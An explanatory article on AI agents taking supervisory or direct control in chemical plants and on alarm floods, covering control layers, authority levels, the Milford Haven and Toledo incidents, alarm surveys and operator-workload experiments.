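# AI agents issuing control actions in industrial plants and the alarm flood problem

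## How a process plant is controlled and where an AI agent fits

Refineries, chemical plants and similar sites move liquids and gases continuously through heated vessels, columns and pumps. Automatic controllers make most of the adjustments, and a small crew in a control room makes the rest. Each operator watches one section of the plant from a console, answers its alarms and changes its settings when the automatic controllers are not enough. Researchers and a few companies are now giving parts of the operator's job to AI agents, software that reads the plant's measurements, chooses a change and in some designs makes it. A single fault can set off alarms faster than anyone can read them, a long-standing problem that engineers call an alarm flood (usually defined as more than 10 new alarms in 10 minutes).

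### Control loops

A single heated reactor can show how the layers of control fit together. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a small chemical plant to test AI agents, and its reactor has most of the usual parts. Liquid isopropanol flows in at 100 kilomoles (kmol) an hour. A heating jacket keeps the contents at about 63 °C, and part of the liquid turns into acetone and hydrogen. The hydrogen leaves through a vent valve, and the liquid flows through an outlet to a distillation column. The plant is hypothetical and its limits should not be copied, but they provide specific numbers to illustrate each layer.

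| Measurement | What the loop moves | Permitted setpoints | Automatic trips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level (amount of liquid) | Outlet flow | 40–60 kmol | At 72 kmol, stop feed and heating; at 20 kmol, stop heating and outlet |
| Temperature | Jacket heating | 52–67 °C | At 75 °C, stop heating and start emergency cooling |
| Pressure | Hydrogen vent | 2.5–3.4 bar | At 4.00 bar, stop heating and open all vents; at 4.35 bar, also cut the feed and stop the plant |

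Each row describes a control loop: a sensor, a controller, and something the controller can move. Together such loops make up regulatory control, and the target value of each is its setpoint. Once a minute the controller takes the error *e*, which is the setpoint minus the measurement, and computes its output *u*:

*u* = *b* + *K*·*e* + *I*

Here *b* is the normal output, *K* is a fixed gain, and *I* is a running total that grows by (*K*/*T*)·*e*·Δ*t* at each step, where *T* is a time constant and Δ*t* is the one minute between steps. In the temperature loop, *K* is 0.03 per degree and *T* is 0.12 hours. If the vessel is 2 degrees too cold, the term *K*·*e* immediately raises the heating from its normal 0.61 of full output to 0.67. The running total then adds about 0.008 every minute until the gap closes. Without the running total, the vessel could stay slightly too cold indefinitely.

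Most chemical processes run only on proportional-integral control of this kind, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025). It works well near a steady state, but each loop has only one measurement and one actuator. If the pressure sensor starts to read 1.2 bar low, which is one of the faults in the simulation, the controller will narrow the vent to bring the reading back up to 3.0 bar, at which point the true pressure would be 4.2 bar. If the feed pump stops, no loop in the plant can start the standby pump beside it.

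Many plants run advanced control above the loops to coordinate them. Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the plant to predict how several measurements will respond to possible moves. From the moves that stay within stated limits, it picks those with the best predicted result. It carries out the first move, measures again and repeats the calculation.

*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) notes two weaknesses in this layer: composition analysers are often out of service, and operators often leave advanced loops in manual. When a severe disturbance or failing equipment breaks the assumptions behind the automatic layers, only alarms, people and emergency shutdown remain.

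### Alarms and the operator

ISA-18.2, the alarm standard of the International Society of Automation, defines an alarm as a sound or visible signal that alerts the operator to "an equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition requiring a timely response". The 2009 edition did not include the word "timely".

The requirement for a response is the one that plants most often ignore. In *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems*, Dunn and Sands, co-chairs of the committee behind the standard, write that "if there was no operator, there would be no alarms," and they complain that plants use alarms to make operators "aware" of things. An operator who hears many alarms that require no action stops reacting to the ones that require it. Dunn and Sands recommend a separate list of alerts for conditions that only deserve attention. They add that when a plant reviews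 its alarms one at a time, it is not uncommon for half of them to be removed.

If the heated vessel's outlet blocks completely while feed keeps arriving at 100 kmol an hour, the level climbs from 60 kmol to the trip at 72 kmol in about seven minutes. A high-level alarm at 66 kmol would leave the operator about three and a half minutes to notice it, work out the cause and cut the feed. An alarm at 71 kmol would leave only 36 seconds, which is too short to be useful. The international alarm standard, IEC 62682, as quoted by the OPC Foundation, calls this interval the allowable response time, meaning the longest the operator can take to act and still avoid the consequence. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), wants every alarm to have a defined response and to leave enough time for it.

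If the operator misses the alarm, the expected result is a trip, because the protective system should still work. Dunn and Sands insist that engineers set an alarm's priority by the next event in the chain, here a shutdown, and not by the overflow that would follow if the trip failed too. Alarms mostly prevent lost production, and they keep the protective system from having to act.

The consultancy exida's *Alarm Management* page explains that, under this definition, an alarm must be meant for the operator, so a limit that only triggers a control action or a log entry is not an alarm. By that reasoning, a limit that only starts an AI agent is not an alarm either. A notice that the agent has lowered the feed rate is at most an alert. But if the agent asks the operator to approve a feed cut within three minutes, the request signals an abnormal condition and needs a timely response, so it takes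 up the same attention as an alarm even if alarm counts don't include it.

### Trips and relief valves

If nobody acts in time, the safety instrumented system brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement reaches a hard limit. It has its own sensors, logic and valves. Vyas and Mercangöz give their protective logic the true state of the simulated plant, so the faulty pressure sensor that misleads the control loop has no effect on the trip at 4.00 bar. Under HSE's *Control systems* guidance, real plants should have the same independence between control and protection, and a trip should not reset itself without good reason.

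A trip is safe but expensive, and the automatic layers soon trigger one if no one acts. In the simulation, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop when neither an operator nor an agent intervened. That share depends on which faults were chosen, so it is a poor guide to how often real plants stop. It does show how much a plant needs operators to keep it running, often with simple remedies such as starting a spare pump.

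Relief devices come last. A relief valve opens by itself when the pressure exceeds a set value, without a computer or person. Plants may add scrubbers and flares behind it. Control Engineering's *How to keep process facilities safe* explains that plants need so many independent layers because every layer will fail at some point.

All of a plant's protection layers can be off at once. AIChE (2019), the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, described an accident at a site where the material tended to solidify unless steam pressure kept it moving. Staff routinely disabled safeguards to maintain production. At the time of the accident, the pressure control was in manual, the high-pressure interlock was bypassed, and the relief valves were out of action because they had leaked after earlier openings. The accident caused tens of millions of dollars in damage. The people on site could switch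 off every layer, which is a good argument for not giving an AI agent the same ability.

### Four degrees of authority

The simulated plant processes each command in a fixed order. It starts with the control loop's request, then applies supervisory changes, any override from the protective system, and finally the effects of any equipment faults. The AI agent acts at the supervisory step, where it may change a setpoint within the ranges in the table, alter the feed rate, start a spare pump, request an auxiliary operation such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. It cannot retune a loop, write a value to a valve, move a trip limit or bypass a trip. An active trip overrides the agent's action, and if a valve is jammed, neither the agent nor the trip can move it.

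Other designs give the agent more or less control than this. The useful distinction between them is where the agent's output goes, because that determines which people or systems can still stop a bad decision.

An agent with the least authority only advises. It might display a message that the pressure sensor's reading is inconsistent with the rest of the plant, and the operator decides what to do. Alhazmi puts the recent work on language models for fault diagnosis in this group.

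An agent with somewhat more authority prepares the change itself, such as a new feed rate, and asks a person to approve it before it takes effect. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, favours this arrangement. It advises plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, warning that problems could escalate before operators become aware of them.

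A supervisory agent of the kind in the simulation changes setpoints within limits without waiting for approval. Alhazmi tested another on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated plant in control research. That agent could adjust nine setpoints, switch on control loops that engineers had already built, run four prepared procedures (including production cuts of 25% and 50%), or order a controlled shutdown. Raising the vessel's temperature setpoint by 2 degrees has the same immediate effect on the heating as a 2-degree drop in the vessel's temperature. Vyas and Mercangöz warn that a setpoint inside its permitted range can still drive the process into an unsafe state.

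In the most direct arrangement, the agent writes to valves or heaters itself, replacing the control loop. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) had a language model set the power of two heaters on a laboratory temperature rig. It performed about as well as a conventional controller, though a bench-top heater is forgiving to control. The main difference from the previous arrangement probably appears when the agent stalls. If the agent was only changing setpoints, the loop keeps holding the last one, but if it was writing to the valve, the valve stays where it was and nothing corrects it unless someone has built a fallback.

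Many scales divide authority more finely. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work, and *The autonomous industrial plant* (2020) adapts the six levels used for self-driving cars to process plants. On any scale, authority depends on what an agent is permitted to do, not on how capable it is, so a very capable model may be permitted only to advise. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes this distinction explicit. It also contrasts a coding agent, whose changes a programmer can undo, with an agent that sends commands to a chemical process. Restoring a setpoint to its old value takes a second, but it does not recover hydrogen that has already left through the vent.

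### Trained controllers and language models

Two different technologies are called AI control. One is reinforcement learning, which Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*. A training program tries out moves, often on a simulated process, and each move receives a penalty, for example for distance from the target or for energy use. Over many trials, the program adjusts a function that maps measurements to moves until the total penalty is low. The finished controller applies that function, whereas model predictive control solves an optimisation with an explicit model every time it acts. A reinforcement learning controller can tune or replace an ordinary loop, or sit above the loops and choose their setpoints.

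The standard method does not guarantee that the plant will be stable or that a measurement will settle exactly on its setpoint, which are the two things control engineers ask for first. Data from a real process is also expensive to collect, so some researchers train first on an approximate model and then on the real process. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes extensive training, simulation and validation as essential before any deployment. At least one AI controller has been deployed, on a distillation column in Japan, according to Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*

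A language-model agent needs no training on the plant. It receives text listing measurements, active alarms, procedures and limits, and returns an action with a justification. Alhazmi used general-purpose models without further training. An engineer would only need to regenerate the half of the instructions that describes the process to move the agent to another plant. Such agents are appealing for handling faults that nobody anticipated, where the remedy is spread across drawings and procedures.

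Language models also have different weaknesses. They may invent the name of a component, propose something infeasible or ignore what a valve can deliver. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) consider them unsuitable as direct controllers for these reasons. The laboratory heater shows that direct control is possible, but the result does little to resolve these concerns for a plant where a single wrong output matters.

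Speed is another limit. Vyas and colleagues think cloud-hosted models suit tasks that allow tens of seconds per decision. Half a minute is acceptable when the level trip is seven minutes away, but far too slow when a task requires a reaction within milliseconds. The *OperAItor* tests paused the simulation while the model computed its answer, so the results do not show that an agent can keep up with a plant running in real time.

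CISA and its partners are stricter still, and write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants. Language models also differ from trained controllers for the person at the console, because they produce sentences that someone may have to read, rather than numbers.

### The operator as fallback

Designers of these systems often rely on a person to take over when the AI fails. At the third autonomy level in ABB's *Autonomous systems*, the operator must be ready to take over whenever the system asks. In the laboratory heater design, control passes to a conservative backup policy or a human operator once the agent has used up its attempts. CISA and its partners want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. Vyas and colleagues prefer an engineered safety fallback, which does not depend on anyone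 being available, though someone must still return the plant to normal operation afterwards.

The operator already takes over when the control loops or advanced control fail, and must now do the same for the agent. These failures are likely to coincide, because a fault that defeats the agent has probably defeated the loops beneath it. The operator would then have to take over when the console is busiest. By that point the agent may have added its own diagnoses, alerts and approval requests, and CISA and its partners list false alarms from AI among the distractions that lead operators to make further mistakes. But an agent that corrects an upset early could equally well prevent most of the alarms. Whether an agent adds to the operator's load or reduces it depends on how alarm floods arise, how much an operator can absorb, and how often the agent is wrong.

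## How one fault produces hundreds of alarms

Suppose the outlet valve of the heated vessel jams shut in a plant whose engineers put an alarm on nearly every measurement. The outlet flow immediately drops to zero. That sets off a low-flow alarm at the vessel and another at the distillation column, where a second meter measures the same stream. The level controller signals the valve to open, but the valve doesn't move, so a third alarm sounds for the mismatch. Three and a half minutes later, the level reaches 66 kmol and the high-level alarm sounds. By then the column is running short of liquid, and its level, temperature and product flow cross their alarm limits.

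At 72 kmol the protective system stops the feed and the heating. This is the correct response, but it triggers more alarms: the trip, the stopped feed pump, low feed flow, low heating, and, minutes later, a cold vessel and too little hydrogen. One jammed valve has now produced 13 alarms, and only the mismatch alarm directly identifies the valve.

This plant has one vessel and one column, but real consoles cover far more equipment. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's (CSB) final report on a fire in Ohio, *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), describes a console where one operator normally watched five process units and a flare.

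### How the count grows

Process units pass liquids, gases, heat and fuel to one another, so a disturbance in one soon reaches the next. Control loops hide it at first. A level loop keeps the level in its own vessel steady by changing the outflow, which passes the disturbance to the next vessel. Once a valve is fully open or fully shut, its loop can no longer compensate, and measurements that had looked steady for several minutes may cross their limits together. Shared fuel or steam can also spread the disturbance between units that exchange no product. The number of alarms depends on how many measurements the fault affects, so a single fault can cause a flood.

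Many of these alarms are redundant. Hollifield, in *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, attributes much of the problem to how easy alarms are to create. A simple temperature sensor may come with a dozen types of alarm, and an engineer can switch each one on with a click. If the engineer switches on a high alarm, a very high alarm and an alarm for rapid change, one rise in temperature can set off all three. Priorities often don't help the operator sort them out. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, describes plants that give similar priority to the alarm for a cause and the alarms for its effects.

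A single alarm can also sound many times. Suppose the vessel's true level is exactly at the 66 kmol limit and the sensor is slightly noisy, so each reading is equally likely to fall above or below the limit. A new alarm starts whenever a reading below the limit is followed by one above it, which happens for ½ × ½ = ¼ of the readings. At one reading a second, the alarm sounds 15 times a minute even though nothing in the vessel is changing. Engineers call this chattering, and usually prevent it with a short delay or a deadband, which keeps the alarm active until the level has fallen some way below the limit.

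Chattering accounts for a large share of all alarms. In one system that Hollifield describes, two alarms sounded about 48,000 times in 30 days. Spread evenly, that is 11 every 10 minutes, enough to keep the console in a flood all month without any other alarm. Across 15 power plant projects, Hollifield's employer, PAS, found that chattering alarms made up 52% of all alarm occurrences. PAS works on improving alarm systems, so the plants it sees probably have worse alarm problems than average.

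After a trip, alarms also arise because engineers usually choose alarm limits for a running plant. A low-flow alarm is useful while a pump is working, but low flow is expected once someone has shut the pump down on purpose. Unless the alarm settings change with the state of the equipment, every stopped pump, cold furnace and empty line adds its own alarm while the operator is trying to find out why the unit stopped. CSB notes that a unit in shutdown may not need most of its alarms.

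### Measuring a flood

Most of the numbers that plants use come from the ISA-18.2 standard and EEMUA 191, an older guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, founded by plant owners and operators. Both define load per operator or console.

The simplest measure is the average alarm rate. About one new alarm every 10 minutes, or 150 a day, is acceptable, and about two every 10 minutes is the most an operator can manage over the long run. ISA-18.2 also recommends that a console be in flood less than 1% of the time, and that no 10-minute period contain more than 10 alarms. It bases these targets on at least 30 days of data.

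EEMUA 191 has a separate scale for the period after a major upset. Fewer than 10 alarms in 10 minutes should be manageable, though perhaps not if several need a complex response. Between 20 and 100 is "hard to cope with". More than 100 is "definitely excessive", and the guide expects the operator to stop using the alarm system altogether. (How well these limits match what people can do is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

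To count floods, an analyst also needs a rule for when one ends. The IChemE Safety Centre starts a flood when the rate exceeds 10 alarms in 10 minutes and ends it when the rate drops below five. The gap between the two thresholds works like a deadband, so a console that alternates between 9 and 11 alarms per period has one long flood instead of many short ones. If successive 10-minute periods contain 4, 14, 30, 8, 6 and 3 alarms, the flood begins in the second period and ends in the sixth, although only two periods exceed 10.

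Whether an analyst finds a flood also depends on how the periods are chosen. If nine alarms arrive between 8:08 and 8:10 and nine more between 8:10 and 8:12, an analyst who uses fixed 10-minute blocks will count nine in each and find no flood. A sliding window of the same length would contain all 18.

A console can have a serious alarm flood and still meet its target for average alarm rate. Hollifield gives the example of a week that met the target with an average of 138 alarms a day, or 0.96 every 10 minutes. That week included one flood of 118 alarms in 40 minutes and another of 134 in 30 minutes. If the operator could handle 10 alarms in each 10-minute period, 182 of those 252 alarms would have gone unanswered. The two floods took up 70 minutes, about 0.7% of the week, so the console would also have met the target for time in flood, and only the peak alarm rate would have shown the problem.

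### Milford Haven, 1994

The best-known alarm flood in the process industries began on the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, when a thunderstorm disturbed several units at once at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Lightning started a fire that forced the crude distillation unit to shut down. By the end of the morning, staff had also shut down all of the Pembroke Cracking Company's units on the site except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. An explosion came from the cracker about five hours after the trouble began.

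According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve had shut, while the control system showed the valve as open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system into the flare line. The knock-out drum on that line, which catches liquid before the gas is burned, filled too. Liquid broke through into the drum's outlet pipe, and the pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped and ignited at a source 110 metres away. The explosion disabled the flare system, so it was safest to let the fires burn, and they lasted until Tuesday evening.

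HSE's full investigation report, published in 1997, gives the alarm count. In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms. The rate, converted to the usual measure, was

275 ÷ 10.7 × 10 ≈ 257 alarms in 10 minutes,

or about 26 times the flood threshold. An alarm arrived every 2.3 seconds. Even if the operators had divided them equally, each would have faced about 128 in 10 minutes, nearly 13 times the threshold and above the level at which EEMUA 191 expects people to give up on the alarm system. HSE could count from only one surviving alarm journal, so the true number may be higher.

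Priorities were of little use because 87% of the plant's roughly 2,040 configured alarms were high priority. Current guidance is that about 5% of the alarms that sound should be high priority. If the 275 alarms had the same mix as the whole system, an operator who ignored everything below high priority would still have had about 240 to deal with.

The most important alarm, the flare drum's high-level alarm, sounded about 25 minutes before the explosion, and nobody is known to have seen it. Until 1991, an automatic system would have pumped the liquid out of the drum at that point. A modification that year added a manual step, so somebody had to notice that the drum was filling and act. HSE found that the company had modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences.

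The drum alarm sounded about 14 minutes before the final 10.7 minutes in which the 275 alarms were counted, so that count does not explain why the operators missed it, although it is sometimes cited as the reason. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* provides better evidence, describing a barrage of alarms over the five hours before the explosion. The console was probably already overloaded when the drum alarm sounded, although the alarm rate at that moment is unknown.

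HSE warned against treating the alarms as the sole cause. It also blamed the faulty valve, poor maintenance, the modification, control-room displays that gave no overview of the process, and the decision to keep the unit running. With fewer alarms, an operator would still have seen the valve shown as open, and would have had to work out from the surrounding flows and levels that it was shut. But 25 minutes was ample time to start a pump, and a clear alarm from the drum might have been enough even for an operator who never found the original fault. HSE also recommended that a plant's ultimate safety should not rely on an operator responding to an alarm.

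### Toledo, 2022

The CSB traced how a fairly minor disturbance at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo spread from one unit to the next over almost 24 hours and ended in a fatal fire.

Shortly after 7 p.m. on 19 September 2022, water began to collect in the drum that receives naphtha, a light flammable liquid, from the top of the crude oil tower. Some hours later the water spilled into the naphtha stream and flowed to the coker gas plant, which removes sulphur from gas. There it overflowed into another tower and raised the pressure in a set of heat exchangers downstream. Just after 7 a.m. two relief valves opened, the piping shook violently and a small drain line broke off. The leaking naphtha did not ignite, but the leak led to the emergency shutdown of the naphtha hydrotreater, and staff bypassed the coker gas plant.

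The crude tower kept running, but its naphtha could now go only to a storage tank. The tower exceeded its pressure limit 11 times during the rest of the day shift. At 4:56 p.m. the night shift removed all the light crude from the tower's feed, which upset the tower again and rapidly filled the overhead drum. To lower the drum's level, an operator opened a valve at 5:41 p.m. and sent naphtha to the coker gas plant's tower, which was then handling only vapour. That tower filled and overflowed through the bypass line into the fuel gas drum, which normally holds only gas for the refinery's furnaces and boilers.

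The fuel gas drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m. It was correctly set up as a high-priority alarm with its own colour. The console received 55 alarms between 6:10 and 6:17, and the control room took about six minutes to radio the outside operators to check the drum. They found it full and drained it as fast as they could, eventually releasing naphtha onto the ground. The naphtha ignited at about 6:46 p.m. and killed two of them, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. The valve feeding the overflow stayed open until 7:04 p.m.

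Operators took two of the steps in this sequence, changing the feed and opening the valve, to try to bring the plant back under control. A supervisory agent that changes a feed rate or reroutes a stream could spread a disturbance in the same way. This is an inference from how the units connect, since no AI agent was involved at Toledo.

Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m. the console recorded 3,712 alarms, an average of about 52 every 10 minutes. On the night shift, before the fire, it recorded between 24 and 281 in each 10-minute period. Two operators shared a console that normally had one. One had worked alone in the control room for less than a month, and the other, who had six years' experience, had come in to help. One of them later recalled that by the time the fuel gas drum was filling, "almost everything's in manual and alarms are still just pouring in."

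CSB found that the 765 alarms that sounded between 5:30 and 6:45 p.m. came from 203 tags, which are the labels for individual measurements and devices. The six most frequent alarms made up 47.2% of the total, and one of them sounded 22 times in one minute. CSB concluded that the flood would have been more manageable if the refinery had made fuller use of deadbands and delays.

That is likely true. Chattering made the flood much worse, but the spread of the disturbance would have caused one anyway. Without the six worst alarms, the operators would still have received about 404 alarms in 75 minutes, or 54 every 10 minutes. If every tag had sounded only once, they would have received 203, or 27 every 10 minutes. That is still nearly three times the flood threshold and in the range that EEMUA rates as hard to cope with.

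The most frequent alarm was for high flow from the coker gas plant to the fuel gas drum. It kept repeating because liquid was passing through a meter that normally measured gas, which made it one of the best clues to where the naphtha was coming from. CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. An operator had also shelved (temporarily hidden) the two high-level alarms on the overflowing tower. Shelving is a legitimate way to quieten alarms that the operator already knows about, but here it removed the other obvious sign of the source from the active alarm list.

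How long the flood lasted depends on the rule for ending it. Only two 10-minute periods between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. had fewer than 10 alarms: one with five, starting at 7:20 a.m., and one with three, starting at 4:20 p.m. CSB treats the whole day as one flood of nearly 12 hours. Under the IChemE Safety Centre's rule, only the second lull is quiet enough to end the flood. That gives one flood of about nine hours and 20 minutes, and another that began soon afterwards and was still going when the naphtha ignited. The choice of rule makes no practical difference to the people at the console, but it would change a plant's monthly statistics on the number and length of its floods.

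| Measure | Target | Hollifield's example week | Toledo, 20 September 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | About 1 | 0.96 | 42 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | 0.7% | 69% |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | At least 45 | At least 281 |

The Toledo column covers the full 24 hours, including the aftermath of the fire. Even this day looks much less severe when measured over a month. It had 99 ten-minute periods in flood, and a 30-day month has 4,320, so the console would have spent 2.3% of the month in flood if the other 29 days had no floods. The IChemE Safety Centre rates that as sub-optimal and reserves "poor" for values above 2.5%. CSB similarly points out that the 1% target allows 7.2 hours of flood a month, all of which could fall on one person's shift.

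Under ISA-18.2, plants are already supposed to analyse the number, length, size and peak rate of their alarm floods, but the standard has no targets for a single flood, and CSB asked for some. According to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025), the International Society of Automation intends to add them, and the recommendation was still open in May 2025. The refinery's new owner analyses alarm floods daily as well as monthly, and CSB has closed the corresponding recommendation.

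The alarm flood's contribution to the deaths is harder to establish than its size. CSB lists it as one of five contributing factors and says that operators who were less overloaded might have found the source and stopped the flow. Fewer alarms would have given them more time to think, but they had no written procedure for liquid in the fuel gas drum and would have had to work out a response largely on their own. The same bypass had filled the drum with naphtha in 2019, but the company had not installed engineered safeguards against a repeat or properly told its operators what had happened.

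### Normal running and upsets at 37 consoles

Milford Haven and Toledo are well documented because they ended in disaster, so they can't show how common alarm floods are. The most useful evidence of that here is a survey by the Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, an industry group that studies how plants handle upsets. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) reports 90 monthly sets of alarm data from 37 consoles, mostly in North American refineries and petrochemical plants.

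Average alarm rates were fairly good, with a mean of 2.3 alarms every 10 minutes and a median of 1.77, compared with about 5 in an earlier HSE survey. About a third of the consoles met EEMUA's recommendation of less than one alarm every 10 minutes, and roughly another quarter averaged between one and two.

The peaks were much worse. None of the 37 consoles stayed within 10 alarms per 10 minutes throughout its data. Two never exceeded 20 in any 10-minute period. The other 35 had periods with 31 to 50 alarms, and 24 consoles, or 65%, had at least one period with more than 100. So most consoles reached, at least briefly, the level EEMUA calls definitely excessive, including some whose averages must have been acceptable.

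The survey has weaknesses that bias its results in different directions. The monthly averages include upsets and shutdowns, which the software of the time could not easily separate, so the rates for normal running were probably lower than reported. But companies could more easily get data from their better consoles, so rates across the industry were probably higher. Reising and Montgomery also did not match the peaks to known upsets, so the two best consoles may have had excellent alarm systems or just a quiet few months.

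One site allowed a more direct comparison between good and bad design, because it had two newer units whose alarms had been fully rationalised and two older units of the same types with little or no rationalisation. The newer units had about 40% more tags and suffered a complete trip during the three months of data, while the older ones ran without a trip. Even so, the older units had up to seven times the average alarm rate of the newer ones, and two to three times as many bursts of more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes. Excluding the month of the trip, their average alarm rate was up to 20 times that of the newer units. A badly designed alarm system can evidently produce floods without a major upset.

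The number of configured alarms seems to matter less than one might expect. Another site increased its total by nearly 20% during a rationalisation, yet its average alarm rate fell by about a third. Across the whole survey, no single characteristic of a console predicted its alarm rate well, and a statistical model with five factors accounted for only about half of the variation. Consoles with more rationalisation and more sophisticated control tended to have lower rates. Rates were higher at consoles where staff checked the average more often, perhaps because companies watch their worst consoles most closely.

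Lowering the average alarm rate also does not necessarily prevent floods. A third site, with more than 10 consoles, cut its average by about 75% in six months, mostly by finding and fixing the worst individual alarms, but it still had high alarm rates after major upsets. Reising and Montgomery concluded that meeting the target for upsets would require alarm settings that change with the state of the plant.

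The survey is more than 20 years old, and alarm software has improved since, but the Toledo console's record shows much the same gap between normal running and upsets. In January 2022, eight months before the fire, the console averaged 0.8 alarms every 10 minutes, which would have placed it among the best third of the consoles surveyed.

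## How many alarms an operator can handle

The threshold of 10 alarms in 10 minutes did not come from an experiment. The human factors engineer David Strobhar said in an interview for Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010) that EEMUA had set its limits mostly by consensus and that ISA-18.2 had adopted essentially the same numbers. The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of refiners, control-system suppliers and academics that Strobhar's firm manages, paid Louisiana State University to test the limits.

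### The pipeline experiments

The first study, reported in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010), had 39 volunteers, mainly engineering and construction management students, run a simulated liquid pipeline. Each completed ten scenarios, covering five alarm rates (1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 alarms per 10 minutes) on two displays. One display listed alarms in the order they sounded, and the other grouped them by priority. Uhack recorded how long people took to acknowledge an alarm and to respond to it, and whether the response was correct.

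Response times were about the same at every rate up to 10. They rose sharply at 20, and alarms began to queue. Accuracy also differed significantly between alarm rates and between displays. The students kept up with high-priority alarms at 20 by neglecting low-priority ones, and they did about 40% better when the display grouped alarms by priority. Uhack tested no rates between 10 and 20, so the decline could start anywhere in that range.

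Strobhar and Craig Harvey, who led the research at the university, list the first study's weaknesses in Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* The participants were students, each run lasted only 10 minutes, and a third of the alarms were high priority. For the second study, they recruited 25 working pipeline and refinery operators, extended the runs to an hour, and used the standards' recommended mix of 5% high-priority, 15% medium-priority and 80% low-priority alarms. They also raised the rates to 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per 10 minutes.

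The professionals averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest alarm rate and almost 26 at the highest. Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, found that response times differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms per 10 minutes, and that a queue began to build at 30. Buddaraju also measured accuracy, but the reported change is in response time. Like the students, the professionals made time for the more important alarms by spending less on the low-priority ones.

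The professionals also repeated part of the student test. At 10 alarms per 10 minutes the two groups performed about equally well, but at 20 the professionals were about twice as fast. A plant could easily overestimate a new operator who has only worked quiet shifts. At Toledo, one of the two people at the console had worked alone for less than a month.

Grouping alarms by priority helped the professionals less. Their average times were shorter with the grouped display, and 80% preferred it, but the difference in times was not statistically significant. Strobhar and Harvey suggest that the professionals had too few high-priority alarms for grouping to matter. At 20 alarms per 10 minutes, the students had between six and seven high-priority alarms. If 5% of alarms were high priority, a console would need about 133 alarms in 10 minutes to produce as many.

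The design of the second study is another possible explanation. Buddaraju compared the two displays at 20 and 25 alarms per 10 minutes, but tested 30 only with the grouped display. Grouping made a clear difference for the students at the rate that overloaded them. The professionals became overloaded at 30, where there was no ungrouped display for comparison, so the study is weak evidence that grouping fails to help experienced operators in a flood. Datta's *Effect of different alarm interfaces on controller response* (2014), a later experiment at the same university, tested 31 participants at 10 and 20 alarms per 10 minutes and again found that the type of display significantly affected both speed and accuracy.

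### From seconds per alarm to workload

An alarm rate says little about workload unless one also knows how long each alarm takes. If *n* alarms arrive in 10 minutes and each occupies the operator for *s* seconds, then

load = *n* × *s* / 600

At a load of 1, alarms take up all of the operator's time, and above 1 a backlog forms. At the lowest rate in the professional study, 15 alarms at 19 seconds each take 285 seconds, a load of 0.48. At the highest rate, 30 alarms at 26 seconds each take 780 seconds, a load of 1.30.

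If the 26 seconds in the second result are all work, the operator can finish only 23 of every 30 alarms and would have about 41 waiting at the end of the hour. But the published summaries of the study do not define "seconds per alarm". In the student study, the researchers measured the time to *start* corrective action, which suggests that they started the clock when the alarm sounded. If they did the same with the professionals, the 26 seconds include any time an alarm waited while the operator dealt with another.

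Including the waiting time would make the sum too high. Suppose two alarms sound together and each needs 10 seconds of work. The operator responds to the first after 10 seconds and to the second after 20. The response times add up to 30 seconds, but the operator has worked for only 20.

If the response times include waiting, the formula gives the average number of unanswered alarms at any moment, which would be 1.3 at the highest rate, rather than the share of time the operator is busy. A simple queueing model, in which alarms arrive at random, handling times vary and the operator takes one alarm at a time, gives a rough idea of the difference. In this model, average response times of 19 seconds at the lowest rate and 26 seconds at the highest correspond to about 13 and 11 seconds of work, so the operator would be busy 32% and 57% of the time. The same measurements at the highest rate could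 therefore describe an operator with 30% too much to do or one who is free more than 40% of the time.

The true figure is hard to determine, partly because a time to the start of a response would also leave out the last of the five steps Hollifield counts in handling an alarm: detecting it, investigating, deciding, acting, and watching the process to make sure the action worked. Alarms that never received a response may also be missing from the average. The queue the researchers saw at 30 alarms per 10 minutes is better evidence of a limit than the 780-second total.

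In both studies the operator had almost nothing else to do. On a real console, an operator must also use the same 600 seconds for phone and radio calls, routine adjustments, paperwork, and any messages from an AI agent. Strobhar and Harvey therefore treat their results as an upper limit. The participants also knew that alarms were coming, unlike an operator several hours into a quiet night shift.

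### Reading alarms and responding to them

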